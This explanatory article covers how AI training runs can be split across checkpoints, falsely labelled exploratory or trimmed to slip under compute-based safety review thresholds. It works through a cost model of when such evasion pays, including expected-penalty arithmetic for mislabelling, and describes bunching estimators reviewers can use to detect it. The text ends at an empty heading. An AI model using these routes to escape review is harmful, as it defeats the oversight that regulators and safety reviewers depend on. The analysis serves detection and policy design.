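# How AI experiments can be split, relabeled or sized to avoid safety review, and how reviewers respond

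## What review thresholds are and how an experiment can stay below them

A review threshold is a limit on size, capability or category beyond which someone must examine or report an AI experiment. Governments have begun to write thresholds into law, and AI developers set their own. The main legal thresholds are based on size, measured by the computation used to train a model. An experiment below a threshold gets less scrutiny or none. Its planners can stay below by splitting a large project into smaller ones, describing it as a kind of work that the rule treats more lightly, or keeping its size just under the limit.

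### Training runs and their size

The parameters of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts those numbers a little at a time. A training run is one continuous period of training. During a run, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals. A later run can start from a checkpoint instead of from scratch, so engineers can split one long run into two.

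Most finished models are produced by several training runs. In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Post-training then shapes the resulting model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts toward the behavior that scored well. Each later stage starts from a checkpoint saved in an earlier one. A model's lineage is the whole chain of runs and checkpoints that led to it.

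Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure the total work done, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that rate. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need more than 5,000 of these processors running at the same rate for a week.

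There are two usual ways to arrive at a total, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission with the same main title, explain. One starts from the hardware: the number of chips, multiplied by their speed and the time they ran, with an allowance for the capacity that stood idle. The other starts from the model. For a standard design, a common rule of thumb is

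training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data.

### Why reviewers sort by size

A careful safety review takes specialists' time, and many training runs are small jobs whose output nobody will ever use. If reviewers examined every run, they would spend much of their effort on the runs least likely to have problems. They need a quick first test to pick out the runs worth a closer look.

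Heim and Koessler base their case for computation as that test on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training computation grows. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objectives. There are also practical reasons. A developer can estimate the computation before a run begins, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. A company that rents out computing power can potentially check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. And since computation costs money, a high cutoff exempts small developers. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, includes similar considerations. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, it must consider how well a developer can tell before training whether the law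 will cover it, and how well outsiders can verify the answer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

All of this supports using computation as a first filter, not as a final measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy because a model's size does not reliably show whether it is harmful, and because better algorithms gradually reduce the computation needed for the same capability. One of their recommendations is also dated. In 2024 they advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. The largest addition they knew of was about 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. A year later Erben and colleagues reported that the link between pretraining computation and capability had weakened, as developers came to rely on synthetic data and on models that compute for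 longer before they answer. They recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters.

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text before any post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), interprets them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. That would mean nearly all of the progress between them came from post-training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of data. If Mowshowitz is even roughly right, a reviewer who looks only at the size of the pretraining run can miss the stage in which a model gained most of its abilities.

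### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the current legal thresholds. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). The Act then classes it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

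California and New York set the figure ten times higher. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it covers developers as soon as they start a run they intend to take past that point. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the same almost word for word. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the bill's closing sections set the starting date at 1 January 2027.

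| Law | Threshold | What follows above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the provider may contest | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force; enacted 29 September 2025 |
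| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties and the same revenue line; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It was still a bill at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast also reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that the White House has tried to override state AI laws without a statute, by executive order and other means.

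### A developer's own review

A company's internal review has its own triggers, separate from the legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet the Californian and European requirements, so it adopts the legal definitions and their cutoffs. But the company's Preparedness Framework, its own scheme for managing severe risks, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". A model can therefore fall below every threshold in the table and still come under internal review, which may depend on what the model can do or on the stage of the work.

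California and New York both require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from their frontier models, and to comply with it. An internal review threshold therefore becomes binding under these laws if the company includes it in the published framework, but not if it appears only in an internal handbook. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first failure to comply and up to $3 million for each later one.

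### Splitting, relabeling and bunching

Suppose a laboratory requires a safety review for every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A team plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, the run needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it must be reviewed.

Splitting means dividing one project into parts that each fall below the threshold. Suppose a team plans to train a model on two trillion tokens in a single run. It instead trains on the first trillion, saves a checkpoint and ends the job at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A week later it starts a new job from that checkpoint and trains on the second trillion. The laboratory's log lists two runs, each well under the threshold, but the finished model has used the full 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and should differ little from the one originally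 planned.

Relabeling changes the description of a run without splitting it. It works only where the rule treats some category of work more lightly. Suppose the laboratory waives the full review for exploratory runs, whose models the staff will study and then discard. The team labels its run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exploratory, although it plans to put the model into a product. Real rules have similar categories. The EU definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

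Bunching is an unusual concentration of cases just on the favorable side of a threshold. One run can only contribute to this pattern. The team's run would contribute if the team cut its data to 1.65 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 1 percent below the cutoff.

Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds on computation are hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less computation generally gets a less capable and so less risky model. That holds for the team that trims its data, which avoids review but gives up 17.5 percent of the planned training and gets a somewhat weaker model. The argument does not apply to the split run or the relabeled one, because the model in both cases receives all the planned training.

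### Why the pattern alone proves nothing

Laboratories routinely run small experiments for reasons unrelated to review. Engineers test the code and data on a cheap run before starting an expensive one. In an ablation, they remove or change one component, train again and compare the results, which takes a separate run for every component. In a scaling-law experiment, they train a series of increasingly large models and fit a curve to the results to predict how the large run will turn out. A single small trial is a poor guide because some methods help little at small scale and much more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. To learn how a method scales, a team must test it at several sizes, and nearly all of those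 tests will fall below any sensible review threshold.

Suppose the invented laboratory's log shows twelve runs of 10²³ FLOP each by one team, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The dates, sizes and team name could be the same whether these were an ablation study or one large run split into twelve. In an ablation study, every run starts from scratch with one component changed, so no model receives more than 10²³ FLOP. But if each run after the first continued from the previous checkpoint, the final model received the full 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the twelve should have gone to review as one run.

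Even a continuous lineage can have an innocent explanation. After a hardware fault ends a job, engineers may restart it from the last checkpoint under a new number. Developers routinely follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, so 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP of the first and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP of the second also add up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run may stop at 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP because the data ran out or the team's chip allotment expired. A team may accurately label a model exploratory, and the company may later decide to release it because it turned out so well.

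### Avoidance, breach and error

A team that meant to stay out of review still may not have broken a rule. The laboratory's rule covers "any run above 10²⁴ FLOP" but doesn't cover related runs together. A team that trains in two halves and logs both accurately has engaged in lawful avoidance, because it has complied with the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Under an aggregation rule, which adds related parts together before comparing them with the threshold, the same two halves would need review, and skipping it would be a breach. (California and the EU already count later training of a model toward its total.) An anti-avoidance rule, which disregards an arrangement made mainly to escape an obligation, would have the same effect, but the reviewer would have to establish why the team divided the work.

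Trimming a run to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP complies with either form of the rule if the figure is accurate and no related training adds to it, though a broad enough anti-avoidance rule might cover it. Relabeling comes closest to breaking the rule, because it normally requires someone to state a purpose they know is false. It is lawful only where the category is loose enough for the description to fit.

Honest misclassification involves no such knowledge, and the counting methods make it easy. Suppose the chips assigned to the planned run could have performed 3 × 10²⁴ operations at full rated speed. If they ran at 40 percent of that speed, the run used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An engineer who assumes 33 percent will record 9.9 × 10²³, the same figure as for a deliberately trimmed run. Heim and Koessler found no standard way to measure compute in 2024, and Erben and colleagues add that frequent updates make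 it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

The state laws similarly distinguish falsehoods from mistakes. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. They also forbid large frontier developers to make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. By that standard, the engineer's 33 percent figure would need some basis, such as measurements from earlier runs on the same chips.

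## Why a cutoff gives researchers a reason to avoid it

A team that plans a training run slightly above a cutoff can often avoid the whole review by making a small change, which may be less of a burden than the review. Tax economists have long studied the same choice among people whose incomes are near a threshold, and their terms and a little algebra also apply to training runs.

### Notches and kinks

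A notch is a threshold at which the total burden of compliance jumps. The invented laboratory's rule creates one at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of exactly that size needs no review, while a run 1 percent larger needs the same full review as a run ten times the size. The EU, California and New York thresholds are also notches, because a whole set of duties begins once a model passes them.

At a kink, the burden of each further unit rises but the total does not jump. Income tax brackets usually work this way, so someone who earns a dollar over the limit pays the higher rate only on that dollar. The laboratory would create a kink if it required one hour of review for every 10²² FLOP above the cutoff. A team that exceeded the cutoff by 1 percent would need one hour of review and would have little reason to trim its run. Under the notch, the same team can avoid the entire review by trimming 1 percent.

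### A model of the choice

The model below shows, under simple assumptions, how far above the cutoff a team's plans would have to be before trimming them was no longer worthwhile. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data from AI laboratories.

Let c be the size of a run in FLOP, p the price of one FLOP, and A a number that expresses how much the team values a better model. The run is worth

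A ln(c) − pc

to the team, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm means that every doubling of the run adds the same value, 0.69A, although each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. This fits the pattern that Heim and Koessler draw from scaling laws, in which roughly steady gains on tasks require exponential growth in computation.

Without a review, the team enlarges its run until one more FLOP is worth exactly what it costs. An extra FLOP is worth A/c, so the team stops where A/c = p, and its preferred size is A/p. A is therefore also the amount the team would spend on computation without a review, since p × A/p = A.

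Suppose that any run above a cutoff c* must undergo a review that places a burden K on the team, including staff time, delay and the chance that the reviewers demand changes. A team whose preferred size exceeds the cutoff can either keep that size and accept K, or shrink the run to c* and avoid the review. It has no reason to choose a size in between, because it would give up computation and still face the review.

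Let r be the preferred size divided by the cutoff. Shrinking lowers the value of the model by A ln r and lowers the computing bill by A(1 − 1/r). The team's net loss is the difference, and it shrinks the run when

A(ln r − 1 + 1/r) < K.

For the run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example, r is 1.2. If its computing bill is $2 million, shrinking the run to the cutoff loses value equal to 18.2 percent of the bill but saves 16.7 percent of it. The net loss is about 1.6 percent of the bill, or $31,000. The team will trim the run if the review would cost it more than that.

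The same formula gives the largest run that a team would shrink for a given cost of review:

| Cost of review as a share of the computing bill (K/A) | Largest preferred size that shrinks to the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 times the cutoff |
| 1% | 1.16 times |
| 5% | 1.40 times |
| 10% | 1.62 times |
| 50% | 3.3 times |

If review above the cutoff cost every team 1 percent of its computing bill, all runs that teams would have preferred to make up to about 16 percent larger than the cutoff would pile up at the cutoff, leaving a gap just above it. Economists look for this pile and gap when they estimate bunching from real data. A kink, such as a 10 percent surcharge on each FLOP above the cutoff, produces the pile without the gap. Runs planned up to 10 percent above the cutoff would stop at it, and larger ones would shrink by about 9 percent.

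Actual runs would not match the model exactly. A team may have a fixed dataset or rent its chips by the week, and it may not know exactly how much computation a run will use. Because of these obstacles, which economists call frictions, some runs fall in the range that the model predicts will be empty, and cautious teams stop some way below the cutoff.

### Why a cheap review has a large effect

If a review costs 5 percent of the computing bill, teams will shrink runs that would otherwise have been up to 40 percent above the cutoff in order to avoid it. Even if the review cost one-fiftieth as much, they would still shrink runs up to about 5 percent above the cutoff. A team enlarges its run until the last FLOP are barely worth their price, so it loses little by giving them up.

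For a run slightly above the cutoff, shrinking to avoid review loses a team roughly A × x²/2, where A is its computing bill and x is the fraction by which its preferred size exceeds the cutoff. A team 2 percent above the cutoff loses only about 0.02 percent of its bill. Shrinking is worthwhile when the loss is less than K, the cost of a review, which is the case up to a fraction of about √(2K/A) above the cutoff. Because this range varies with the square root of K, halving the cost of a review narrows it by only about 30 percent.

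Some review costs are about the same for small and large runs, so they make up a larger share of a run's cost when the cutoff is low. If a review costs $100,000 in staff time, that is 5 percent of a $2 million computing bill, enough to make trimming worthwhile for runs up to 40 percent above the cutoff. For a $200 million bill, the share is 0.05 percent, and trimming is worthwhile only for runs up to about 3 percent above the cutoff. A low internal cutoff can therefore lead to more trimming than a high legal one, even if the paperwork is identical.

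Delay is different because its cost can grow with the run. Suppose a run needs its chips for 100 days, and they sit idle for ten days while the team waits for approval. The wait alone adds 10 percent to the computing bill, whatever its size. To avoid that wait, a team would shrink a run that was up to 62 percent over the cutoff.

These figures depend on a slightly smaller model being only slightly less valuable. A team that must beat a competitor's score may regard a model that falls just short as nearly worthless, and would then accept the review. Trimming also has little appeal for a run planned far above the cutoff. Shrinking costs 19 percent of the computing bill for a run planned at twice the cutoff, and 140 percent for one planned at ten times the cutoff. On these assumptions, medium-sized projects planned near the line should cause most of the bunching just below the cutoff, and flagship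 runs meant to be ten times larger than their predecessors should cause hardly any.

### What each route costs

Trimming an experiment to stay under the cutoff normally breaks no rule, so a cautious team that does it has nothing to hide and usually risks no penalty. However, the team has to use less computation than it otherwise would.

Splitting a run preserves its computation but adds overhead, because engineers must save and reload a checkpoint, keep separate records and perhaps wait for chips again. Suppose each additional part costs 0.2 percent of the computing bill. Splitting the run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP into the two parts it needs then costs 0.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for trimming it. A run ten times the cutoff needs ten parts, so splitting it costs 1.8 percent, compared with 140 percent for trimming. Where a rule counts every job separately, splitting therefore becomes more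 attractive relative to trimming as the project grows. Under an aggregation rule, splitting gains the team nothing unless it also conceals that the parts belong together and accepts the risk of a penalty.

Relabeling requires neither less computation nor more engineering. A team that describes production work as exploratory pays almost nothing except the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If the review would cost ten days and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the team gains on average unless

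0.05 × penalty > 10 days,

which means that the penalty must exceed the equivalent of 200 days. If the team has to undergo the skipped review after it is caught, those ten days count toward the 200. At a 50 percent chance of detection, a penalty of just over 20 days would be enough. At 1 percent it would have to exceed 1,000 days.

The same arithmetic applies to fines. At a 5 percent chance of detection, New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation becomes an expected fine of $50,000, half the cost of the $100,000 review above. Lost customers and damaged careers can raise the total penalty well beyond the fine. But the company pays the fine, so a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may give it little weight compared with the ten days the team gains.

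Relabeling repeatedly is riskier than doing it once. If a team relabels ten runs, each with an independent 5 percent chance of detection, reviewers have a 40 percent chance of catching it at least once. But the team also avoids 100 days of review, so repetition alone does not remove the incentive to relabel. The incentive weakens if one discovery leads reviewers to reopen and penalize the earlier runs.

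### When avoiding review also reduces risk

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts computation to escape review also cuts the risk. They base this partly on a contrast with measures that are easier to manipulate. A developer can make a model underperform on a capability test without removing the capability. It can also prune a model, deleting some of its parameters after training, without necessarily making it less capable. In an April 2024 forerunner of the paper, Heim also argued that developers already face enormous pressure to economize on computation and so have little waste to cut.

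The argument holds for bunching, although the reduction in risk is small. A run reduced from 1.16 times the cutoff to the cutoff loses about 14 percent of its computation. On the model's logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of what a doubling would add. Reviewers therefore miss a model only slightly weaker than one they would have examined. Since Heim and Koessler consider computation only a very crude proxy for risk, a model just below the cutoff may be no safer than one just above it. Still, trimming cannot hide a model much larger than the cutoff allows.

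The argument assumes, even for trimmed runs, that the training method stays the same. If a team finds an algorithm that needs a sixth less computation, its run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP fits under the cutoff with no loss of capability. Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep thresholds under review partly for this reason. Reviewers no longer see the model, even if the team adopted the algorithm only to save money.

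Post-training creates a larger gap. Heim estimated in 2024 that it could improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20 would. Under a rule that counts only pretraining, which Heim and Koessler recommended at the time, a team could trim its pretraining by a sixth and make up the loss in post-training, which wouldn't count. To address this, they propose setting the cutoff according to what models can do after post-training, perhaps with a safety buffer of about a factor of ten. They expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of growth in computation. OpenAI's recent figures on text prediction cast some doubt on that expectation, if Mowshowitz interprets them correctly. Even if they were right, a team near the cutoff only needs to recover what it trimmed, which is about 14 percent of a run planned at 1.16 times the cutoff and 29 percent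 of one planned at 1.40 times.

A split run still uses all the planned computation, so the finished model is no less risky. Heim's reply addressed developers who might split a run among several cloud providers so that none saw a run above the threshold. He assumed a threshold slightly above the computation used to train the largest existing models. A next-generation model usually needs about ten times as much computation as its predecessor, so the developer would need more than ten providers with enough spare capacity. It would also have to coordinate the work across them and avoid detection.

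This makes splitting across providers look difficult for the largest projects. The argument is much weaker for a laboratory that divides a run over time on its own chips, since the second job can start where the first one stopped. It also depends on the threshold being near the frontier. The invented laboratory's cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the frontier, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that several models had probably already passed the European threshold of 10²⁵.

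The circumvention argument is strongest for the route that makes a team give up the most computation. It offers no protection against relabeling, because a false description doesn't change the model or reduce the computation a team can use.

### Deadlines and unfair treatment

A team with a deadline may lose far more than ten days to a ten-day review if the review causes it to miss its reserved time on a cluster. If that loss equals half the computing bill, the model predicts that the team would shrink a run as large as 3.3 times the cutoff to avoid review. A deadline also makes relabeling more tempting, because the penalty needed to deter it rises in proportion to the loss from review.

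Many researchers will not make a false statement even when doing so would save them time on average. Suppose a researcher would accept up to eight days of delay rather than lie. If review takes ten days and a lie has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the expected penalty has to exceed only the remaining two days, so any penalty above 40 days will deter the lie. If the researcher comes to resent the reviewers and would now accept only three days of delay, the penalty has to exceed 140 days, even though the review is no longer than before.

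The evidence that unfair treatment has this effect comes from medicine and the social sciences. American universities and hospitals have institutional review boards, committees that must approve most research on human subjects before it begins. In *The IRB Paradox*, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005) argued that overzealous boards may encourage investigators who feel unjustly treated to deceive them, and that the boards will rarely detect it.

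*Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006) describes investigators who avoided scrutiny, some by methods similar to relabeling. One, who considered her review board arrogant, collected most of her research data through ordinary class assignments and homework. When she found something interesting, she asked the board for permission to use data already gathered for "non-research purposes". Another overwhelmed reviewers with tedious detail and distorted or left out whatever the board might object to. A third did not submit his studies at all.

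*Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) describes other cases that arose from delay and rejection. One investigator routinely began collecting data before approval because she thought reviews took too long. Another lost two appeals, then submitted a paper with contrived data and claimed his procedures had followed the board's requirements. Koocher also recalled that a board administrator sympathized with investigators who run large laboratories and fear layoffs if their funding lapses.

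The evidence behind these stories is informal. Koocher described an anonymous postal survey that sent more than 1,000 questionnaires to federally funded investigators and psychologists and received roughly 400 to 600 replies. Some respondents telephoned to tell their stories. Keith-Spiegel described the published examples as anecdotes she had heard from researchers at various institutions. Either way, the cases show how some people evaded review but not how often it happens, and investigators with a grievance had more reason to come forward. Keith-Spiegel thought the more extreme evasions were less likely in biomedical research, where the risk to subjects may be greater.

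Keith-Spiegel and Koocher explain the conduct through organizational justice theory, which predicts more misconduct when people see a system as unfair, arbitrary or biased. People judge fairness by whether the procedure is consistent and gives them a voice, whether the decision makers treat them with respect, and whether anyone explains the decision. One of Keith-Spiegel's colleagues received a board's decision as a form letter with a cross in the box marked "Disapproved". In a national survey that Keith-Spiegel cites in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*, federally funded investigators ranked qualities of this kind at the top of what they wanted from a board, and protection of research participants seventh.

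Spellecy and May (2012) list complaints about reviewers who demand consent forms so long that they hinder consent, or changes that would improve a study's design without making it safer. A safety reviewer who tells an AI team to run a better experiment could provoke the same objection. *From anonymity to "open doors"* (2012) found that boards often tried to improve relations with researchers, but how and how much they did so varied widely. The study drew on interviews with leaders from 34 of the 60 American boards contacted, and with 12 other members and administrators.

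Keith-Spiegel also tested the theory with a short invented story. Researchers read about an investigator who committed some form of scientific misconduct after a board turned him down. The versions differed in how fairly the board treated him. Readers who thought the board had treated him unfairly sympathized with him much more, although they still disapproved of what he did. Because the study varied the treatment deliberately, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the anecdotes are. However, it measured sympathy for someone else's misconduct, and readers who sympathize may never evade a review themselves.

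Martinson, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, found that scientists who perceived more injustice also admitted more misbehavior. Their data came from a 2002 survey sent to 4,160 early-career and 3,600 midcareer scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to *What Do Mentoring and Training ... Have to Do with Scientists' Misbehavior?*. About 42 percent, or 3,247, gave usable answers. *Do Researchers Learn to Overlook Misbehavior?*, by Heitman, Anestidou and colleagues, reports that a third of these respondents admitted at least one recent serious misbehavior. The most common were poor record keeping, changing a study under pressure from a funder, and dropping data points on a gut feeling. These are failures of research practice, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of how many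 scientists evade review.

A second survey, mailed in 2006 and 2007, went to 5,000 randomly selected faculty members in biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading American research universities. *The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity* (Martinson, Crain and colleagues, 2010) also found that researchers who felt fairly treated reported more exemplary conduct and less misconduct. Those who were overcommitted to work and felt unfairly treated reported more misbehavior, which may matter for teams under heavy deadlines.

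Both surveys relied on scientists' own accounts, and neither can establish whether the sense of unfairness or the rule-breaking came first. Someone who has broken a rule may later call the system unfair to justify it. Studies of other workplaces suggest a modest relationship. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites average correlations with harmful conduct at work of −0.22 for fair procedures and −0.28 for fair outcomes, which account for about 5 and 8 percent of the variation between people. Neither Martinson survey covered AI developers, whose reviews differ from those of ethics boards in at least one way that affects the odds of detection, since a large training run leaves a record of chip use that a classroom assignment does not.

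## How bunching is measured

Economists use a bunching estimator to measure the pile of cases below a threshold and any gap above it. They developed the method on tax returns and later applied it to thresholds that trigger inspections or legal duties. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) links the method's growth to the increased availability of administrative data, such as complete national tax records.

### The procedure

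The researcher sorts all cases by size into bins of equal width and counts the cases in each bin. Avoidance may distort the counts in some bins near the threshold, so the researcher leaves out those bins, called the excluded window. The researcher then fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining bins and extends it across the window. The curve estimates the counterfactual, the counts that would have occurred without the threshold.

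Excess mass is how many more cases fall in the window below the threshold than the curve predicts. Missing mass is the shortfall above the threshold. If cases moved from just above the threshold to just below it, the two numbers should be about equal. A large difference suggests that the curve is wrong or that some cases went elsewhere.

The excess mass also shows how far cases moved. Suppose every team that planned a run within a distance Δ above the cutoff shrinks it to the cutoff. If the counterfactual density there is h₀ runs per unit of size, the number of runs that move is B = h₀ × Δ. Therefore

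Δ = B / h₀,

or excess mass divided by counterfactual density. Some teams will shrink a run from further above the cutoff than others, so Δ is an average across teams of the greatest distance each would accept. Economists call it the average response. Most of the runs that move start closer to the cutoff than that.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented laboratory, which reviews every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, examines its run records after two years. It groups the runs by the base-10 logarithm of their size, which puts the cutoff at 24. Each bin is 0.1 wide, so its upper limit is about 1.26 times its lower limit in FLOP. A run of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP goes in the bin below the cutoff because the laboratory reviews only larger runs.

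| Size (log₁₀ FLOP) | Runs in the log | Runs expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7 to 23.8 | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| 23.8 to 23.9 | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| 23.9 to 24.0 | 34 | 20 | +14 |
| 24.0 to 24.1 | 9 | 18 | −9 |
| 24.1 to 24.2 | 12 | 17 | −5 |
| 24.2 to 24.3 | 17 | 15 | +2 |
| 24.3 to 24.4 | 13 | 14 | −1 |

The expected numbers are read from a straight line fitted to the two bins at each end of the table, then rounded to whole runs. The three middle bins are the excluded window. The excess mass is 14 runs, and the missing mass is 9 + 5 = 14 runs.

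The counterfactual density is 20 runs per 0.1, or 200 per log unit, so the average response is 14/200 = 0.07 log units. Since 10^0.07 is about 1.17, the average team would shrink a run planned at up to 17 percent above the cutoff. Shrinking a run from the top of that range to the cutoff reduces its planned computation by about 15 percent. In the earlier notch model, a review costing about 1.2 percent of the computing bill would produce this response.

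If the expected number is 20 and the runs are independent, chance would put 34 or more in that bin about 3 times in 1,000. But runs in the same project are not independent, and a single ablation study with twelve runs of equal size could account for most of the excess. The laboratory can guard against this by counting projects instead of runs. It should also check whether runs are missing above the cutoff, because an ablation study adds runs to one bin without removing any from the others.

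### How the method developed

In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used American tax returns to look for bunching at kinks, the incomes where marginal tax rates change. He found it around the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for people with low earnings, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain this. He also found bunching where the first income tax bracket begins, but at no other kink.

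Denmark had a larger kink and more complete data. In *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) analyzed 17.9 million annual records of wage earners from 1994 to 2001. At the top tax cutoff, which was 267,600 kroner in 2000, the amount a worker kept from each additional krone fell by about 30 percent. They grouped incomes into bins of 1,000 kroner, excluded those within 7,500 kroner of the cutoff and fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to the rest. They also raised the curve above the cutoff until the total under it matched the actual number of workers, since the extra people at the kink had come from higher incomes.

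The excess was 0.81 times the number of workers expected in an average bin of the window. By the formula above, that is an average response of about 810 kroner, or 0.3 percent of the cutoff. The same ratio was 1.79 for married women, 0.25 for single men and 3.54 for teachers. Military personnel showed no significant bunching.

The Danish government moved the tax cutoff each year, and between 1997 and 2001 the bump in the distribution followed the cutoff rather than inflation or average wage growth. This is stronger evidence of a tax response than a good polynomial fit in any one year, because a bump could have nothing to do with tax.

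At a smaller kink, where the amount that workers kept fell by about 10 percent, the excess was only 0.06. Chetty and colleagues calculated that it would have been 0.16 if workers had responded as strongly as they did at the large kink. They attribute the difference to the effort of finding a job with different hours, which a small gain does not justify. The self-employed, who can adjust their income more easily, bunched sharply at both kinks. If training teams find it similarly hard to adjust their runs, a review that requires little effort may cause less trimming than the notch model predicts. But a team that can change a run's size by editing one number is more like the self-employed.

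*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) extended the method to notches, which also leave a gap above the threshold. It used about a million Pakistani income tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket applied one rate to a person's whole income, so crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax on every rupee. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for the self-employed rose by 2.5 percentage points, which added 7,500 rupees to the bill, so someone who earned 301,000 rupees could have worked less and taken home more.

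No one who understood the schedule and could adjust freely would stay in such a range. Yet 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed people expected there did stay, as did about 90 percent of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem used these people to measure frictions, including ignorance of the tax rules. If a is the share who stay put for such reasons, then

average response without frictions = B / [h₀ × (1 − a)].

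On this basis, most notches would reduce income by 5 to 15 percent once people overcame the frictions. Kleven and Waseem consider the correction conservative because people with less to gain are less likely to adjust their income. They also calculated an upper estimate from the point where the observed counts rejoin the curve.

Suppose that half of the runs expected within 1 percent above the cutoff in the invented log are still there, even though teams would lose almost nothing by trimming them. The average response without frictions would then be 0.14 log units instead of 0.07, so teams would shrink runs planned up to 38 percent above the cutoff. The notch model would imply a review cost of 4.7 percent of the computing bill instead of 1.2 percent. The upper estimate of the response is about 0.2 log units, or 58 percent, because the counts return to the line at 24.2.

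A later version of the Pakistani study, included as a chapter in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, adds data from 2009 and reports that the share of people who stayed in these ranges slowly declined. A new review threshold may likewise produce little bunching at first and more as teams learn how it works.

Another chapter examines Pakistani companies, which paid the higher of a tax on profits and a small tax on sales. Most firms switched from one tax to the other at a profit rate of 1.43 percent, and many reported profits close to that rate. The excess of firms near it was 4.44 times the height of the curve in the combined data for 2006, 2007 and 2009, but only 0.02 times in 2008, when the government suspended the sales tax. A laboratory could run a similar test by moving or suspending its cutoff and checking whether the excess of runs near it moves or disappears.

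### Thresholds that bring scrutiny

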